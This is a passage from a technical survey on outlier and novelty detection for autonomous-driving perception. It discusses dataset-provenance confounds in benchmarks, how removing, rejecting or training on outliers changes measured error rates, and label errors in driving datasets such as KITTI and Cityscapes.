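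The argument is much weaker for choosing which clips to review. If every car in a fleet has the same camera and drives in the same city, every clip has the same provenance, so provenance can't help rank them. If the cameras or cities differ, the manufacturer already knows which camera each car has and where it was driving, so it doesn't need an outlier score to tell it. An outlier score is more useful for detecting unrecorded changes, such as a tilted camera or a dirty lens.

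The argument fails when the goal is to find unfamiliar objects. If a score depends on where a frame came from, it will be high for every frame after a change of camera, whether or not the frame contains a sofa. The car would either stop for no reason or need a higher threshold, and the sofa would still not stand out from the rest of the footage.

### Controls for a fair test

Pavuluri and colleagues recommend two controls, taking both groups from every source and adding a supervised probe. Their study and the background-box test also suggest others. A researcher who claims that a score detects novelty should do the following:

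1. **Take ordinary frames and outliers from every dataset.** With 50 of each from both nuScenes and BDD100K, a score that recognises only the dataset has an AUROC of 0.5. In the usual design, it would have 1.
2. **Report the result within each dataset as well as overall.** If one dataset's scores are generally higher, pooling can hide a real ability to detect outliers. Lee and colleagues give an example with box sizes, in which a score has an AUROC of 0.92 within each size but only 0.71 when one threshold range covers both.
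3. **Run a provenance classifier on the same test.** If a classifier trained only to recognise datasets does as well as the outlier score, the result is no evidence of novelty detection. Researchers should also measure how well the outlier score itself separates the datasets, using ordinary frames only, so that unusual events cannot contribute.
4. **Train a supervised probe on the same features.** If the probe works and the outlier score doesn't, the features contain the information and the score fails to use it. If both fail, the features may lack the information, or there may be too few labels or too much disagreement about them.

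The probe gives only a rough upper bound. A more flexible classifier or more labels could raise it, and in the test on 83 clips, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC almost as high as the probe's.

For object detectors, the background-box check is easy to add because it needs no new labels. It is especially useful when the driving dataset itself has no labelled outliers.

### Which benchmarks meet them

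The table compares the main tests by where their examples come from.

| Test | Ordinary examples | Outliers | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavuluri and colleagues, first test | nuScenes | Mostly Waymo and BDD100K | Provenance |
| Pavuluri and colleagues, second test | nuScenes | nuScenes | Only 20 positives |
| VOS benchmark, driving version | BDD100K | MS-COCO or OpenImages | Provenance, framing and known classes among the outliers |
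| Near-OoD and Far-OoD | BDD100K | OpenImages | Provenance and framing |
| nuScenes OOD | nuScenes | Rare nuScenes classes | One category supplies 74% of the outliers |
| STU | Lidar points | Points in the same scans | Mostly staged objects |

None of them takes both groups from several datasets. Pavuluri and colleagues wanted such a benchmark, but nuScenes was the only dataset for which they had labels for clips worth reviewing. Their second test comes closest to the full set of controls because it uses only one dataset and they also report a provenance classifier and a supervised probe.

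The nuScenes OOD benchmark is the strongest same-dataset test of unfamiliar objects among these, because it has thousands of outliers that nobody staged. Kösel and colleagues designed it partly because real scenes contain known and unfamiliar objects together, which tests with separate datasets don't reflect. On this benchmark, plain softmax confidence and their own stretched-object method both had an AUROC of 0.89. Normalizing flows, which earlier lidar researchers had tested on objects pasted in from other datasets or simulators, averaged only 0.67.

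Outlier scores can therefore separate unfamiliar objects from known ones even when the dataset does not change. Object size may still account for part of the result, since most of the outliers are much smaller than cars. The high AUROC also overstates how well the monitors work. The benchmark has about 45 ordinary objects for each outlier, and both methods had a low AP.

Benchmarks that score pixels or lidar points within a frame, such as STU and SegmentMeIfYouCan, mostly avoid confusing novelty with a change of dataset, because the ordinary and unusual points come from the same sensor at the same moment. The problem returns when researchers paste the outliers in, as in the synthetic part of Fishyscapes. A pasted sofa, for example, comes from a different photograph than the street, so a method can find it by its edges or lighting without detecting that a sofa is out of place.

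## How excluding, including or training on outliers changes measured reliability

A model's measured error rate on the same recordings depends on what its developers do with the outliers. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 frames, a model gets 2% of the 9,500 ordinary frames wrong (190 errors) and 30% of the 500 outliers (150 errors). Its error rate is 3.4% with the outliers included and 2% without them.

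| Treatment | Frames scored | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every frame | 10,000 | 340 | 3.4% |
| Remove every outlier | 9,500 | 190 | 2.0% |
| Reject the frames that a monitor flags | 9,125 | 210.5 | 2.3% |
| Reweight outliers to 10% of frames | 10,000 | 480 (weighted) | 4.8% |

The monitor in the third row flags 80% of the outliers (400 frames) and 5% of the ordinary frames (475). Coverage is therefore 91.25%, and more than half of the 875 flagged frames are ordinary. The accepted frames include 100 outliers, which account for 30 of the remaining errors.

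The last row applies if outliers make up 10% of the frames on the road instead of 5%. With the monitor running on that road, the error on accepted frames would be 2.6% and coverage would be 87.5%. Rejecting frames therefore makes the error rate less sensitive to the share of outliers, but coverage falls as that share grows.

Monitors don't always work this well. The novelty score that Pavuluri and colleagues tested was barely better than chance at finding clips worth reviewing when all the clips came from nuScenes.

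### When flags and errors are related

The 2.3% figure assumes that, within each group, flagged frames are as likely to have errors as unflagged ones. If the flags covered all 340 errors, the error rate on the accepted frames would be zero. If they covered as few errors as possible, 290 would remain and the rate would be 3.2%.

Smaller departures also change the result. If the model fails on 60% rather than 30% of the outliers that the monitor misses, the error rate rises to 2.6%. If the monitor flags 20% rather than 5% of the errors on ordinary frames, the rate falls to 2.0%.

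The outliers a monitor misses may be ones the network handles well or ones it gets wrong. A monitor may miss thin fog because the fog hardly changes the network's features, in which case the network probably handles it well. But a network that mistakes a lost mattress for road may also produce features typical of road, so the monitor would miss the mattress for the same reason that the network misclassifies it. In the tests by Henriksson and colleagues, stricter rejection sometimes raised the risk for PSPNet.

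Developers can check the assumption by comparing error rates on flagged and unflagged frames within each group. This requires them to annotate the flagged frames too, which they may be tempted not to do because those frames no longer count towards the score.

### A rule for honest exclusion

Removing outliers during testing is honest only if the same monitor, with the same threshold, also removes those frames in the vehicle, and the developer reports coverage beside the error rate. The third treatment in the table meets these conditions, but the second does not, because removing all 500 outliers by hand is equivalent to using a monitor with no misses or false alarms, which no vehicle has. A car with no monitor would make errors on 3.4% of these frames, regardless of the error rate the developer reported.

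Coverage is more informative when developers report it separately for each group. In the example, it is 95% for ordinary frames and 20% for outliers, a difference that can't be seen in the overall figure of 91.25%.

A fallback still has to handle the 875 frames that the monitor rejects. The model would have been wrong on 129.5 of them, or 14.8%. If the fallback fails on 5% of the rejected frames, the whole system makes errors on 2.5% of all frames. If it fails on more than 14.8%, the system does worse than it would without the monitor.

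Few studies remove outlier frames from a driving test set and measure the same model again. Keser and colleagues filtered whole frames before segmentation, but most related studies reject parts of frames, such as pixels (Henriksson and colleagues) or image regions (*Fool Me Once*, 2021). *Fool Me Once* reports a lower risk of misclassification after rejection on the 1,000 WildDash images that a baseline network had segmented worst. Errors are much more common in images chosen this way than in ordinary driving, so the size of that improvement is a poor guide to what rejection would achieve on an ordinary test set.

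### Faults in the data and rare reality

Some outliers come from recording or labelling errors, while others show real but rare things. An outlier score alone cannot distinguish the two. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) ranked the vehicles in Waymo Open by rarity, and the top of the list included oversized trucks, a motorcycle underneath a trailer and boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly. The trucks and the motorcycle belong in a reliability test as they are, but the wrong boxes need correcting first.

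Whether to remove a broken frame from the dataset depends on what damaged it. If a copying error damaged the file after the drive, no vehicle will receive that image, and developers can remove it. If the car's camera or cable caused the damage, other cars will probably have the same fault, so the frame should stay.

A wrong label is a reason to correct the label, but not to drop the frame. Suppose 50 of the 340 errors in the example are on frames with wrong labels, and the model is right on 35 of those frames after reviewers correct the labels. The error rate is then 305 in 10,000, or 3.05%. Dropping all 50 frames would give 2.9%, because it would also remove 15 real errors.

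Reviewers should check labels without knowing whether the model was right. If they look only at the model's errors, they will miss frames where a wrong label agrees with a wrong output, so their corrections can only lower the measured error rate.

| Outlier | Treatment in the test | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| File damaged after the drive | Remove it | Frame, recorded sequence, cause of damage |
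| Image damaged by the car's camera | Keep it and score it with other sensor faults | Type of fault, how long it lasted |
| Wrong or missing label | Correct it and rescore every model | Old and new label, who changed it, score before and after |
| Object that people cannot agree on | Keep the frame and record the disagreement | Share of annotators choosing each class |
| Rare but real scene | Keep it and score its condition separately | Condition, recorded sequence, monitor's decision |

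### How much wrong labels change a score

Label errors are common even in well-known driving datasets. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) deleted, changed and invented labels to train a network to find such errors, and identified 459 real ones in Cityscapes.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people relabel pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Among clear cases at least 25 pixels high, 206 pedestrians had no label or a badly placed one. The count was 129 with a minimum height of 40 pixels, and 862 with very small figures and more doubtful cases included.

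They also found that low-effort correction can make a dataset worse. In the method that took the least work, 11 people judged whether each box contained a pedestrian. This took 38 seconds of work per box, compared with about 125 seconds for the reference labels. The method introduced several hundred errors, and low-quality methods of this kind added more errors than they removed.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more classes and datasets and measured how new labels change detectors' scores. RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L were fine-tuned on the original labels, while Grounding DINO searches for objects by name. The table gives each detector's AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, on the original and new labels.

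| Detector | KITTI, old | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, old | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

Much of the fall in score on KITTI comes from a different decision about which objects count, rather than from mistakes in the old labels. The new labels cover 60% more objects, partly because they include small objects and regions that KITTI had marked "don't care". Detectors trained on the old labels had learned to leave many of these objects out. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80% of annotators agreed, missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original number on KITTI and 3.6% on Cityscapes.

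With the new KITTI labels, Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first among the six detectors Penquitt and colleagues tested, so a developer choosing a detector would have made a different choice. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the detector ranking as largely stable across their four datasets.

Automatic tools cannot yet replace the reviewers. The best method in the same study took the detections that matched no label and sorted them by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes, at its best threshold, it found 44% of the label errors, and only 28% of its proposals were real errors. A developer who deleted everything it proposed would mostly delete good data, probably including correctly labeled rare objects. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) instead looked for KITTI labels that did not fit an image model's features. Most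 of the suspected mislabels it found came from the "don't care" class, and any single model missed a significant share of the potential errors.

### Adding rare examples to training

Training on outliers changes the model itself, so developers have to measure its error on outliers and ordinary frames separately. Suppose the developers of the example model retrain it on similar outliers. Its error on outliers falls from 30% to 15%, but its error on ordinary frames rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The overall error falls from 3.4% to 2.8%. If the developers had removed all outliers from the test, they would have seen only the rise in error on ordinary frames and might have discarded the better model.

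The retrained model makes fewer errors overall only on roads where outliers make up more than about 1.3% of frames. Below that share, developers would have to justify using it by arguing that errors on outliers are more dangerous than errors on ordinary frames, which may well be true when the outlier is a fallen tree.

Jiang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Waymo data, to find which unlabelled objects were worth paying people to label. They trained a lidar detector on the labelled 10% of the training data, ran it on the rest, and fitted a normalizing flow to the features inside its boxes. They counted objects with a low probability under the flow as rare. People labelled 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of those in the remaining data, following each through its whole recording. An automatic labeller handled the others, and they then trained the detector on all the data.

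The rare group was vehicles longer, wider or taller than 7 metres. AP for this group rose by 31%, from 43.6 to about 57, compared with 60.2 for a detector trained with human labels for all the data. For vehicles of regular size, AP was about 90 with either approach, so the gain on large vehicles did not visibly reduce it. When people labelled 6% of the remaining vehicles instead of 3%, the detector matched the fully labelled one on both groups.

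Jiang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which objects to label for training, and selecting rare objects worked better than the alternatives. Selecting objects that the detector had got wrong did not help, because many were far away or hidden and had too few lidar points to learn from. Selecting vehicles by predicted size improved results for large vehicles but gave a lower overall score than selecting by rarity. Predicted error may still be a better basis than rarity for a monitor.

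These results are from 2022 and use size as a crude measure of rarity. *VLMine* (2024), which uses vision-language models to search for rare objects, calls this kind of split "far from ideal" for evaluation. Splitting by size counts an ordinary bus as rare but misses a small car carrying a strange load.

Recent work has focused heavily on finding rare data. *WOD-E2E* (2025) searched driving logs covering millions of miles, using rules and multimodal language models to find difficult segments such as construction zones and debris. The rules rely on automatic labels for objects and their movements, so they may overlook an object that the labeller missed. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) instead scores an image by how rarely each of its elements appears in the collection. It then adjusts for the number of elements, so that a crowded but ordinary street doesn't score as rare.

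*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for rare categories on 423,000 frames from 11 datasets, with labels for 90 such categories. Some categories appear fewer than 50 times. Training a search model for the task improved the results considerably, but the paper still calls them unsatisfactory. A developer who trains on the frames a search returns will therefore miss many rare examples.

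If almost no real examples exist, developers can generate synthetic ones for training. *M4World* (2026) describes a truck carrying large trees, whose branches almost completely hide it from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers adapted a video generator to a few rare clips, produced 500 ten-second clips of the truck and added them to 50,000 real ones. A detector's recall on 99 labelled boxes of these trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, and its mAP on regular data went from 66.7% to 66.8%.

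This is the largest gain on a rare case among these studies, with no measurable loss on ordinary data, but it covers only one kind of object. If the 99 boxes show real trucks, they can only come from a handful of recordings, so the detector may have learned those particular trucks better than tree-carrying trucks in general. Recall also doesn't measure how often the retrained detector reports a truck where there is none.

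### Where the gain on rare cases costs ordinary performance

In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, a detector trained on painted outliers found more than three times as many road obstacles as an ordinary detector, but its mAP on known objects was 1.6 points lower.

Performance on the original data can fall further when developers train only on the new data. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a network first learned Cityscapes and then continued training on the fog, rain, snow and night images of ACDC. It lost much of what it had learned about clear streets, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Adding a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs reduced the forgetting, but the network then learned the new conditions less well. Generating artificial Cityscapes images to preserve the earlier learning made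 the forgetting worse. Training on both datasets together avoided the problem and performed very slightly better than training a separate network on each.

This difference in procedure may explain part of the contrast with *M4World*, where synthetic clips made up only 1% of a training set that still contained all the ordinary ones. A developer who trains a Cityscapes model on snow images should therefore keep the dry-street images in the training set and retest the model on dry streets afterwards.

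Training on difficult images can also improve performance in normal conditions. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) fine-tuned a simulated lane-keeping network on artificially altered images. In normal conditions, its success rate on test roads rose from 64% to 78%, and it did better in simulated weather it had not trained on. The evidence is slight, because the rise in normal conditions means only two fewer failures on about 15 roads. The fine-tuning also used additional roads, which could account for some of the improvement.

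### Removing outliers from training

Much less evidence exists on removing outliers or mislabelled samples from driving training sets. In the nuScenes OOD benchmark, removing every training scene with a rare object lowered the mAP of Kösel and colleagues' detector on the ordinary classes by 1.5 points. The detector's classes did not include the rare categories, so the effect on them is unknown. The removed scenes also contained many ordinary objects, and losing those could explain the fall by itself.

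That experiment removed rare but real cases. The nearest evidence on removing faulty data comes from outside driving. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three methods to find wrong labels among 870,514 apps, then retrained a model that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. No removal improved the model's AUROC. Dropping the 7,598 apps that all three methods suspected lowered it by 0.0003. Dropping the 264,694 apps suspected by one of the methods lowered it by 0.023, because many of them were useful examples.

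App records are very different from street images, so the size of these effects does not carry over to driving, but one of the difficulties probably does. The app test set came from the same collection process as the training set and contained the same label errors, so a model that had learned the correct labels could still lose points for using them. KITTI may have the same problem if developers correct only its training labels. If a detector then learned to find the pedestrians missing from the original labels, those detections would count as false alarms in the test.
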